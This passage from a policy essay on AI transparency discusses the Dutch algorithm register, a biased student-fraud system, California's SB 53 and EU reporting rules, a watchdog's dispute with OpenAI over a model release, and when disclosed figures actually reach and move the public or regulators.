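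The Dutch government opened its algorithm register in December 2022, after a scandal in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The register had roughly 1,000 entries by mid-2025, far more than the British one, but its size is a poor guide to its completeness because many entries describe simple programs that local councils use. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their AI and counted 433 systems, of which only 5% were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems.

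Hidden harm can come to light without a register, as it did with a fraud-detection system at the Dutch student finance agency. In 2023 journalists asked lawyers about students whom the agency had accused of lying about where they lived, and found that nearly all of the students came from migrant families. The government later apologised and set aside €61 million for more than 10,000 students. The pattern was visible across the lawyers' files but not in any single accusation, and the journalists had a large enough audience to force a response. A register entry describing the system's purpose would have helped the journalists only if it had also given the number of accusations in each group.

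### Can a reader catch a developer breaking its own framework?

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and issue a report with each new frontier model. In the report, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators took part. In the EU, developers that follow the code of practice send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office. They have to publish only a summary, and only where it is needed to deal with serious risks. The public can therefore check more under SB 53 than under the EU code, but what it can detect depends on the kind of promise the developer made.

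| What the developer has promised | Can a reader detect a breach? |
|---|---|
| To publish a report when it releases a model | Yes, immediately |
| To run a named test before release | Yes, if the report omits the test |
| To run the test well | Rarely, without the test records |
| To have "adequate" safeguards | Only if the framework defines the word |
| To control models that it uses only internally | No, because those risk assessments go to the state in confidence |

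In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's published framework required extra safeguards against such a model acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also work independently for long periods.

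An outside group found what looked like a breach by comparing two documents, which it could do only because both were public. But the argument then depended on the meaning of one sentence, which the company had written itself. A developer could learn from this to write more vaguely. A report of 120 hours of testing by outside experts proves a breach if the developer promised 200 hours, but no number of hours would prove one if it promised only "appropriate" testing. SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, so a developer can also remove a specific promise once it becomes inconvenient.

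Corporate disclosures tend to become vague even when something has gone wrong. Allmendinger and colleagues looked at companies whose securities filings had warned of a kind of AI harm that then occurred, and found that 88% of the warnings stayed the same afterwards or changed only in general terms. A common minimum list of tests and figures for all developers would leave less room for vagueness and allow readers to compare developers. If one developer reports that its model answered 45% of a set of dangerous biology questions and another reports 60% on a different set, a reader can't tell which model is safer.

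The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores AI developers on 100 items of information. The average score in its 2025 edition was about 41, and companies disclosed particularly little about how people use their models and how the models affect society. The frameworks that SB 53 requires don't fill this gap, since they concern catastrophes rather than diffuse harms.

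### Visible to experts or obvious to everyone?

In the mine, workplace and water cases, information that was already available had more effect once it reached people who had not looked for it. Investors saw mine citations in documents they already read, and households received the water report by post. Putting a figure in a public database makes a harm visible to experts who know where to look, but most other people will never see the figure.

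Published records that only experts read may still change what firms do if those experts have power over the firms. Few borrowers have ever opened the mortgage data, but banks had reason to worry about what a regulator or a campaign group would find there. For most diffuse AI harms, expert scrutiny seems more promising than public pressure. The harm a slightly faulty diagnostic program does to patients shows up only in statistics, and a regulator who has the figures can act without a public outcry. Publicity can also distort priorities, as it did when polluters were ranked by the weight of their emissions.

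But officials can neglect a record, as New York City's department did with employers' audits. Publishing the record lets outsiders put pressure on them. This works best when the information is simple and reaches people when they can use it. For example, a lender could be required to say in every refusal letter that a program had scored the application, and that it refused 30% of applicants from the recipient's district and 20% elsewhere. The difference would not prove that the model was unfair, but it would give thousands of people a reason to ask whether it was, and their complaints would reach the regulator together. There is no similar moment to notify people in a town that is slowly losing trust in its local news.
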